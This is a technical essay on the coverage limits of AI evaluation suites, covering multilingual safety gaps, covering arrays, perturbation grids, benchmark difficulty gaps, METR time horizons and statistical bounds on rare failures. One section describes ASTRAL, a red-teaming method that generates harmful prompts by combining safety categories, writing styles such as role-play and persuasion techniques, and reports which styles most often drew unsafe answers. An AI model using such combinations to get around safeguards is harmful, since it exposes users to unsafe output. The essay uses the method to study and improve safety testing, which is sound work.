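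Crossing the two factors gives 3,285 pairs of a language and a task category, many of which have no datasets. The ten best-resourced languages have datasets in a median of 14 categories. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have them in one to three, mostly translation and sentiment classification. For safety, Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 datasets, counting a dataset once for each language it covers. These cover at most about 25 of the 219 languages, and nearly all are in better-resourced ones. Researchers have tested models in most of these languages, but almost nobody has tested safety in the low-resource ones.

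A good safety score in English and a good translation score in another language are not enough to predict safe behaviour in that language, so evaluators cannot fill these gaps just by assuming that effects add up. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm as speakers of that language would phrase it, and neither score measures this.

Many of the pairs that do have data are less well covered than they appear, because translations from English make up 56% of the dataset-language rows. A translated item keeps the topic and assumptions of the English original, so a suite of translations adds languages without adding the combinations of language and local topic that people ask about. Uppadhyay and colleagues call the overall pattern "wide but thin". They report that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, but their count of 48 out of 219 is 22%.

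Developers leave further gaps when they choose which evaluations to run. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers reported no multilingual dataset for 35% of them and safety tests in more than one language for only four.

### Covering arrays

How few tests can cover every t-way combination? The mathematical object that answers this is the covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per factor. It has strength $t$ if any $t$ columns, wherever they are, contain every combination of $t$ values at least once. NIST gives a five-row example for four two-valued factors. With four of the assistant's factors, cut to two values each, the array looks like this:

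| Language | Prompt length | Attached file | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | short | no | novice |
| English | long | yes | expert |
| Hindi | short | yes | expert |
| Hindi | long | no | expert |
| Hindi | long | yes | novice |

Any two columns show all four pairs of values, so these five tests achieve full 2-way coverage, where testing every combination would take 16.

Any $t$ factors have $v^t$ combinations of values, and each row of such an array covers one of them, so the array needs at least $v^t$ rows. For the ten-factor assistant, that is 16 rows for pairs, 64 for triples and 256 for combinations of four. This lower bound does not depend on the number of factors, $k$. Adding factors does make the array longer, but only slowly, and we can see why with a counting argument.

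Fill $N$ rows at random. A particular t-way combination is absent from one row with probability $1 - v^{-t}$, and from all of them with probability $(1 - v^{-t})^N$. The expected number of missing combinations is therefore

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t \left(1 - v^{-t}\right)^N.$$

Once $N$ is large enough to bring this below 1, at least one way of filling the rows must cover every combination. Adding factors increases only the binomial coefficient, which grows no faster than $k^t$, while each extra row multiplies the expression by a fixed number smaller than 1. So the number of rows needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of $k$. Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of rows for covering pairs of two-valued factors, and *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) reviews these results along with general bounds. Six rows are enough for 10 factors, 10 rows for 126 factors,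 and 20 rows for 92,378 factors.

Exact minimum sizes are known less often when factors have more values. The smallest array covering all pairs of ten three-valued factors has 14 rows, compared with a lower bound of nine, a result from the line of work that includes *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019). For the assistant's ten four-valued factors, the counting argument guarantees an array of 102 rows. A construction by Meagher and Stevens, described by Colbourn, includes every pair of values in just 31 items, or 0.003% of the cells. It starts from one carefully chosen row of ten entries, takes the row's ten rotations, makes three relabelled versions of each and adds one constant row. By the counting argument, 569 rows are enough for all triples and 2,783 for all combinations of four.

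NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists the sizes of arrays, built by a program, that cover every combination of values for any four factors when each factor has six values. The number of tests grows slowly, from 3,713 for ten factors to 6,015 for 20 and 8,455 for 39. Each doubling of the number of factors adds about 2,300 to 2,500 tests. Testing every combination of all ten factors would take about 60 million tests.

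These sizes are minimums for deterministic software, where one test per combination is enough. A language model that fails on one pair of values 10% of the time would probably pass a 31-item array, because each pair occurs in only about two items, which gives about a 19% chance of seeing a failure. If the model also fails 5% of the time everywhere else, the array will produce one or two unrelated failures, and any of the 45 pairs in a failing item could be the cause. The random suite of 5,000 includes each pair about 310 times, enough to estimate that pair's failure rate. For language models, extra items are therefore often most useful for repeating combinations the suite already covers.

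### How many factors a failure involves

Covering arrays can catch most failures with few tests only if most failures depend on few factors. For conventional software, there is evidence that they do. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a series of studies between 1999 and 2004 in which one or two parameters triggered most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A two-factor fault is one that appears only when, for example, altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, for a web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures, two interacting parameters another 30%, and three or fewer almost 90% in total. The 1999–2004 studies found no failure that needed more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that none has been found since.

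NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure involves more than $t$ factors, testing all t-way combinations is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. However, testers and users are especially unlikely to run into a fault that needs eight conditions at once, so records of known failures could understate how common such faults are. NIST's partial answer is that in several studies where exhaustive testing was possible, arrays of strength four to six found every fault that the exhaustive tests found. But exhaustive testing is possible only for systems with few combinations.

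It is less clear why the rule should hold for language models. In a conventional program, a failure often traces to a condition that a programmer wrote, and people seldom write conditions with seven parts. A language model has no such conditions. Its output depends on the whole prompt at once, and several changes that are harmless separately might together cause a failure. *TestifAI* (2026), a proposal for testing deep-learning systems, describes the dominance of low-order interactions as an assumption of combinatorial testing. It also notes that earlier work in deep learning used the method to generate varied inputs without modelling how interactions affect the system's behaviour.

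### ASTRAL's safety tests

In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) built a safety suite for language models around combinations of factors because they considered existing safety datasets unbalanced. Some have many prompts about fraud and few about crimes against animals, and most phrase everything as a plain question or command. ASTRAL describes each test prompt by three factors: 14 safety categories such as terrorism or privacy violation, six writing styles such as slang, misspellings or role-play, and five persuasion techniques such as citing an expert.

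For each combination, GPT-3.5 writes prompts with the required category, style and technique. It draws on 20 prompts per category that had already produced unsafe answers, on examples of each style and technique and, in one version, on a web search for recent news. The system under test then answers the prompts, and GPT-3.5 judges whether the answers are safe. On 706 answers that Ugarte and colleagues had labelled by hand, half of them unsafe, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 90% of the unsafe answers and 97% of the safe ones.

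ASTRAL lets users select combinations with a covering array. Its three factors are 14 categories, six styles and five persuasion techniques. A set of 84 prompts would include every pair of values if each category appeared once with each style and the persuasion techniques rotated among them. In the experiment, however, Ugarte and colleagues used all 420 combinations, with three prompts for each, or 1,260 in all. They compared these with 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, 90 from each category.

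ASTRAL produced more unsafe answers than BeaverTails for all seven models, and more than twice as many for five of them. Its best version produced 22% more for Llama 3 and 31% more for Vicuna. Covering the combinations may not explain the difference, because ASTRAL's prompts were also newer and its generator had seen examples known to work. All three versions in the experiment used the same 420 combinations, so no comparison isolates the effect of coverage.

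The design allows fair comparisons of one factor at a time, because each style appears in 210 prompts, spread evenly across the categories. Role-play was the most effective style overall, followed by technical language, though neither worked well on the two Llama models. The persuasion techniques differed little. But three prompts per combination are too few to tell whether, for example, role-play is especially effective for one category. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Llama 3 the newest. Ugarte and colleagues suggest language as another factor, since a model may be safe in one language and unsafe in another.

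### A grid with every combination

Finding out what a reduced suite misses requires running the full set of combinations. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. It took 1,500 questions from three public datasets and applied five kinds of change to the image (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the text of the question (typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, errors typical of scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capitalisation). Each change came in four strengths, so every question had an unchanged version, 20 with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed and $20 \times 20 = 400$ with both changed. Four open-weight models answered all 441 versions of all 1,500 questions, for 2,646,000 responses.

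The text changes were meant to preserve each question's meaning. They never altered digits, negations or question words, and two annotators who checked 300 altered questions found the meaning unchanged in every one.

Wan and Wang then treated each reduced suite as an acceptance test. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly both unchanged and under all 40 single changes, and counted how many of these it got wrong under at least one of the 400 joint changes. They also applied a stricter test that added 25 "corners", one for each pairing of an image change with a text change, with both at full strength.

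| Model | Questions that pass all single changes | Share of these that fail some joint change | Share still failing somewhere after the 25 corners pass too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 11.4% |

For both Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the joint responses to these questions were wrong, so an average over all conditions would look excellent. The failures were concentrated, with each affected question failing an average of six or seven of its 400 joint conditions. More than a quarter of the questions that passed when changes were tested one at a time had such failures.

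The corners also missed failures because each strength level is a separate random version of the change, so the strongest combination doesn't contain the weaker ones. A stronger setting damages more words, but not necessarily the same words, and a brightness change may go up at one strength and down at another. For Qwen2.5-VL, more than half of the questions that the corners missed failed when the image change was at full strength and the text change was one step below it. Among questions accepted after testing all 100 conditions in which the two strengths match, 8.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.1% for Qwen3-VL still failed in another condition.

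### Choosing 25 queries

Because the grid is complete, Wan and Wang could also compare methods for choosing a small number of queries. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method exposed with 25 joint queries per question.

| Model | Random order | Pairwise covering array | Strongest changes first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
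| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The covering arrays treat a joint change as four factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. Covering every pair of factor values takes at least 25 rows, because the kinds of image and text change can be combined in 25 ways. Wan and Wang built 64 such arrays, and for every model even the best of them exposed fewer affected questions than the strongest-first order.

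The arrays' results also bear on the interaction rule. If two settings alone, such as blur and neighbouring-key errors, made a model fail on a question at any strength, all 64 arrays would expose that question, because each array contains every pair. The least successful array exposed 41% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for Qwen3-VL. More than half of the affected questions therefore fail only under particular combinations of three or four settings.

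A missing factor could explain this as well as complex interactions. In one example, BLIP-2 located a mouse pad correctly when only the image or only the text had changed, but gave the wrong position when the image was compressed and a typing error had turned "side" into "sode". The label "neighbouring-key errors, strength 1" doesn't record that the damaged word was the one that mattered. If the list of factors included which word was damaged, some of these failures might have simple triggers. An array's guarantee also depends on how the evaluator divides the input into factors. If the 20 image versions and the 20 text versions count as two factors with 20 values each, full pairwise coverage takes all 400 conditions.

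The most successful method ranked the 400 conditions by how often the other three models had failed under them, using only images that were not in the test. It exposed 12.6 to 14.8 percentage points more of the affected Qwen questions than the strongest-first order. For BLIP-2 the gain was 5.2 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The method relies on new models failing where older ones failed, which was true here, and an order learned from the target model did hardly better for LLaVA and the Qwen models. It also requires running the complete grid on other models first, which took between 327,000 and 420,000 queries. This is sensible if the results already exist, but it is impossible for a space with a million cells. Even after 25 queries in this order, 7.5% of the accepted questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.5% for Qwen3-VL still failed somewhere in the grid.

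### How far the M3-Test results go

Noise explains little of the gap. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched passing cases turned into failures.

Grading is a weaker point. Exact matches counted as correct automatically, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the same family as one of the models under test, judged the other answers. Wan and Wang re-examined 71 failures that each determined a question's classification on their own, and upheld 57 of them (80%). Some questions in the affected group therefore don't belong there, but far too few to eliminate the gap.

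The percentages are specific to this grid. If the set of questions stays fixed, adding conditions can raise but not lower the share that fails somewhere. With three kinds of change for each channel instead of five, the average share was 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL. The models have between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, which may cope better with typing errors and blur. The changes also affect only how a question looks, not its topic, language or difficulty, so the study provides no direct evidence about combinations like the untested pairs of safety and low-resource languages.

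Its more general lesson for test design is that a model can be more accurate overall but less reliable on particular requests. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 441 versions of each of 385 questions. Qwen3-VL, which is more accurate overall, failed at least one version of 20% of those questions.

### Neuron coverage

The methods so far require a list of factors, and the list may omit one that matters. Researchers who test neural networks have tried to avoid this problem by measuring coverage inside the model. DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the suite covers. It is similar to tracking which lines of a program have been run by its tests, and researchers hope that a suite with high coverage exercises more of the model's behaviour.

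Activating each neuron once is the internal equivalent of 1-way coverage, and it does not ensure that combinations of neurons are covered. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one of the later methods that address this, DeepCT, which keeps a table of neuron combinations and generates inputs for those it has not yet reached. According to the survey, this can require a lot of computation for large models because there are so many combinations.

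It is doubtful that higher neuron coverage means finding more faults. Wan and Wang cite a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which raising coverage did not necessarily find more defects, so they judge suites by the failures they expose. Most of this work concerned image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended it to language models such as BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5, which are built on the transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots. They compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that only contained noise. Any unfamiliar input tends to activate new neurons, so the noisy inputs show how much of the extra coverage comes from novelty alone. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones.

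The measures did better as indicators of variety, rising with input diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and with category balance in 30 of 33. Using neuron coverage to guide test generation raised the number of error-causing inputs by less than 5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the measures are useful for assessing simple diversity but "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. Computing them also requires access to a model's internal activations, which outside evaluators of closed models usually don't have.

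## Gaps in difficulty

A suite can have gaps even along a single dimension, such as difficulty. Covering 20 equal intervals of difficulty takes only 20 well-placed items, so the curse of dimensionality does not apply. But question writers' difficulty ratings can be a poor guide to how hard items are for AI models, as with GPQA-Diamond, so items can cluster in some intervals and leave others empty.

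### A score as an average over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each item at a difficulty $z$ between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). If $s(z)$ is a model's expected success rate at difficulty $z$, a benchmark with items at $z_1, \dots, z_n$ gives the score

$$S_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i) = \int s(z)\, d\nu_B(z).$$

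Here $\nu_B$ is the benchmark's empirical measure, which puts a weight of $1/n$ at the difficulty of each item. The integral is the ordinary average, written to separate the model's contribution, the curve $s$, from the benchmark's, the measure $\nu_B$. A user who cares about a different mix of difficulties, the target distribution $\mu$, would want the score $\int s(z)\, d\mu(z)$.

The 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest average distance that weight has to move along the axis to turn one into the other. If both consist of $n$ equally weighted points, it is the average distance between the points when each set is sorted and paired in order. For example, a suite might have four items at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, while a user wants an even spread, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The paired distances are 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.075, so the Wasserstein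 distance is 0.15.

On these items, model A succeeds at a rate of $0.9 - 0.8z$ and model B at a rate of $0.7 - 0.3z$, so model A is better on easy items.

| | Score on the four items | Score on the even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 50% |
| Model B | 59.5% | 55% |

A leads by 2.5 points on the benchmark, but B leads by 5 under the user's target, a difference of 7.5 points. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on such differences. If the lead of one model over the other changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead under the target by at most $L \cdot W_1$, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. This holds because moving an item's weight a distance $r$ changes its contribution by at most $L \cdot r$, and $W_1$ is the average of those distances. In the example $L$ is 0.5, so the limit is 7.5 points, which equals the actual difference.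 If B's lead under the target had exceeded 7.5 points, the benchmark could not have reversed the order.

Real scores also contain noise, so the version of the bound for repeated runs adds a term, which is 4.3 points at 95% confidence for 500 items run eight times each. More runs shrink this term but don't change $L \cdot W_1$.

### Improvements that fall between items

The four items leave a gap in difficulty between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose further training raises a model's success rate from 40% to 90% throughout that gap and nowhere else. As in the empty-box proof, an evaluator cannot detect this improvement by running the four items, however many times.

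Sun and colleagues prove that, for any benchmark, if the stretch of difficulty where a model improved is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the improvement only 5% of the time. This is no better than announcing an improvement at random one time in 20. An improvement wider than the largest gap must include at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal it, but the number needed can be large. For a benchmark of 30 items and an improvement of 30 points, the bound in their proof guarantees a 95% chance of detection with about 400 runs per item before training and another 400 after. A better test might need fewer.

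Such a sharp boundary is unlikely in practice, because training that helps at difficulty 0.31 would usually help at 0.29 too. The one-parameter IRT model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, rules out both of their failure cases. Under that model, a rise in ability increases the chance of success on every item, and the more able of two AI models is ahead at every difficulty. A benchmark's mix of items could then change the size of the lead but not which model leads. The two theorems therefore matter most for AI models that do not fit the IRT model.

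### Measuring 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues measured both problems in 25 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, agentic tasks, logic, science, instruction following and medicine. For the non-agentic benchmarks, they ran 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They picked one model at random from each of ten tiers of a public leaderboard and added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item 4 to 32 times. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used published results for 15 to 66 models, with one run per task. They estimated each item's difficulty and rescaled the estimates so that each benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1.

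Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty. A benchmark with nearly all its items at the midpoint would have a distance of about 0.25. Eight benchmarks had a gap in difficulty of at least 0.10 between neighbouring items. Only HumanEval, a coding benchmark, met both thresholds.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
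|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (mathematics contest) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

A large benchmark can thus have small gaps and still give most of its weight to a narrow band of difficulty. Suppose one model's lead over another grows from zero to 20 points over half the difficulty range. Then $L$ is 0.4, and at a distance of 0.10 the average lead measured by the benchmark could be off by up to 4 points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

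The gaps in the smallest benchmarks are roughly what chance would produce. If 30 items fell at random between the easiest and the hardest, the largest gap would average about 0.14, and the gaps in the three AIME contests that Sun and colleagues studied range from 0.12 to 0.18. The same calculation for HumanEval's 164 items gives about 0.035, and its actual gap is nearly five times as large. Sun and colleagues rightly argue that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A 30-item contest mainly needs more items, while HumanEval needs items of particular difficulties. The counts of eight and ten are approximate, because several benchmarks lie close to the threshold and the largest gap has a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041.

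### Filling a gap

Sun and colleagues also built BenchFill, a procedure for writing an item of a chosen difficulty. It targets the midpoint of a gap and starts from the four existing items closest to that point. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them four times, guided by nearby items and their difficulties. GPT-5.4 checks the answers, and the 12 original models attempt every valid rewrite to measure its difficulty on the existing scale. The best rewrites become starting points for the next round. The search ends when an item is within 0.01 of the target or after eight rounds, and at least three human experts then check the chosen item.

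On eight benchmarks, three new items cut the sum of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%, with an average of 33%. Generating the same number of rewrites from randomly chosen items, without the feedback between rounds, cut it by 18%. Three perfectly placed items would have cut it by only 35%, because a new item splits a gap in two without closing it.

BenchFill needs many model runs. Filling a single gap can require 128 rewrites, and each of the 12 models attempts each contest rewrite 32 times, so placing one item may take about 49,000 responses. The new items landed an average of 0.005 from their targets, but this is probably optimistic because it comes from the same runs used to select them. A rewritten item may also keep its parent's topic and format, so it would fill a gap in difficulty without broadening the benchmark in other ways.

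### One axis and twelve models

All of these measurements assume that one number describes how hard an item is. Sun and colleagues compared their one-parameter IRT model with a two-parameter version, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The one-parameter version scored better on 21 of 25 benchmarks. The exceptions included AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, which have three of the four largest gaps. The two-parameter fits for these benchmarks had numerical problems, so Sun and colleagues kept the one-parameter version there too.

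They also tried models with two and three latent abilities on the 15 smaller benchmarks, but most of these fits did not produce stable estimates. These failures are weak evidence for a single axis of difficulty, because responses from 12 models contain little information about several abilities at once. If hard geometry and hard algebra call on different abilities, a benchmark can have items at every level of difficulty and still have no hard geometry items.

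Sun and colleagues' difficulty estimates also depend on the models they used. When they left out one of the 12 models at a time, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher. This shows that no single model determines the result, but not that difficulty estimates stay valid as models change, which Burden doubts.

Some items look hard only because their answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such items in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they compared how well the answers fit two hypotheses, that very strong models always choose the official answer or that they never do. Of the 200 items that most favoured "never", 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after weighing the judgments of several strong models. A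 one-parameter fit can only treat such an item as very difficult. Because the hardest item defines the top of the rescaled axis, one mislabelled item could stretch the scale and create a gap that no valid item could fill.

The uniform target is also a choice. Sun and colleagues justify it for evaluators who don't know at which difficulties one model leads another. A target that gives some difficulties less weight will understate the average lead if the lead lies mostly there. Only a uniform target preserves the average lead wherever it lies. But what counts as uniform depends on the difficulty scale. If evaluators measured difficulty by an item's rank within the benchmark, every benchmark would be evenly spread by definition. An evaluator who knows which requests users send has no reason to prefer a uniform target, and Sun and colleagues present it only as a default.

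They also tested whether a more even spread makes rankings more consistent. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they kept a subset of items spread more evenly over difficulty and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, compared with about 0.90 for random subsets of the same size. Much of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Without Minerva-Math, the average rises from 0.93 to 0.95. The correlation did not change for three of the benchmarks.

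### Too few long tasks

Rescaling each benchmark's difficulty to run from 0 to 1 hides a shortage of hard items, because the hardest item always sits at 1, however hard it is. Evaluators need a measure of difficulty from outside the benchmark to see the shortage. METR, a research nonprofit, uses the time skilled people take to complete a task. For each AI agent, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success from this time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

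Long tasks take a lot of human time to calibrate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so calibrating a single 20-hour task takes about two working weeks of a professional's time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

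Having so few tasks affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was made before the enlargement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. METR attributed the upper limit of over 20 hours to limited data. The two horizons imply that, near a 50% success rate, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points, so an error of 10 points in the measured success rate moves the horizon by about a factor of two. With 31 long tasks that each count as a pass or a fail, the standard error near 50% is 9 points, and shorter tasks add little information once a model passes nearly all of them.

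Repeated runs are a poor substitute for new tasks. METR runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Further runs of those tasks would add almost no information.

Models soon outgrew the enlarged suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". In April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is an extrapolation, since the suite had no task longer than 30 hours, according to 4o4-ai's summary of METR's research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). According to the note itself, results become more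 sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturates. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

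ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend across many models is much better established than the horizon of any one model. A remaining worry is that METR may have given the longest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

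METR's latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. No program can check the answers to such tasks automatically, so they differ from the older tasks in kind as well as length. A model's failure on them may reflect weak judgment more than the length of the work, and human time alone cannot separate the two.

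## Rare behaviours and empty cells

A suite can miss failures even in a cell that contains items, if the failures are rare relative to the number of items. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 5,000 conversations about medicines, and a suite includes 200 such conversations. There is a 96% chance that none of the 200 contains dangerous advice. An evaluator who sees no failures then needs to know which failure rates that result rules out.

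### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the assistant fails on a share $p$ of some population of inputs, and the evaluator draws $n$ inputs from it independently. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that make this chance smaller than 5% are implausible after a clean result. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

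The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Like the standard error of an average, the bound doesn't depend on how many factors the inputs have.

If a system passes all 3,000 items, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%. If the items are split evenly into 100 cells, each cell has 30 items and a bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time in every cell has about a 5% chance of passing every item, and so does a system that fails 9.5% of the time in one cell and never in the others. A clean result therefore can't distinguish the two systems, but a user whose requests all come from the bad cell would see a 9.5% failure rate with the second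 system and 0.1% with the first.

If all 3,000 items are clean, the 9.5% bound holds for all 100 cells at once, because a cell with a higher failure rate would show no failures in its 30 items less than 5% of the time. The bound does not hold if the suite has failures and the evaluator picks out the cells without any. If all 100 cells failed 9.5% of the time, about five of them would show no failures by chance.

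Bounding the failure rate in each of the 100 cells at 0.1% takes 300,000 items with no failures. Bounding the overall rate at one in a million takes about 3 million, and at one in a billion about 3 billion, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates for ordinary software. Proofs can reduce the number for such software, but evaluators have no comparable proofs about a language model's answers. If a proof rules out failures on all but 1% of a program's inputs, a one-in-a-billion bound overall requires only a one-in-10-million bound within that 1%, which takes 30 million runs.

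Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result:

| True failure rate | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The two smaller sizes match existing public suites. Kaur concludes that such suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 items as one that fails 1% of the time. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so passing every item barely helps distinguish the two models.

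These calculations treat the items as independent, but many suites consist of variations on a few templates. Suppose 3,000 items come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of items by $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, which leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent items and a bound of roughly 0.34%. Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the formula is only an approximation.

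The bound applies only to the population the items came from. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is limited evidence of a problem, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

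### Pooling information across cells

Applying the overall bound of 0.1% to every cell assumes that all cells have the same failure rate. The 9.5% bound, computed from each cell's own items, assumes that results in one cell carry no information about another. Partial pooling is a compromise that treats the cells' failure rates as draws from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the cells, then updates it with each cell's own results to estimate that cell's rate.

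If the common distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, a cell with $k$ failures in $n$ items has an estimated failure rate of

$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}.$$

The sum $a + b$ acts as the number of extra items added to each cell from the others. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 499.5$, the average rate is 0.1% and each cell gains the equivalent of 500 items. The 95% bound for a cell with 30 clean items is then 0.36% instead of 9.5%. But the bound for a cell with no items is 0.38%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumed distribution.

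This precision assumes that the evaluator has no prior reason to expect some cells to be worse than others and knows how much failure rates vary between cells. A suite with no observed failures provides almost no evidence about that variation. It can't distinguish 100 cells that all fail 0.1% of the time from 99 perfect cells and one bad one, so the evaluator has to assume how much the rates vary. Partial pooling is better justified for ordinary accuracy, where cells score 60% or 80% and the data show how much they differ.

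*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) applies pooling to benchmark subgroups that have few questions. It notes that pooled estimates usually vary less than separate averages but may be biased. This bias is a problem for safety because pooling makes an unusually bad cell look more like the others. One way to limit it is to pool only cells that plausibly resemble each other. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information among the subdomains within a domain but treats the domains themselves as independent.

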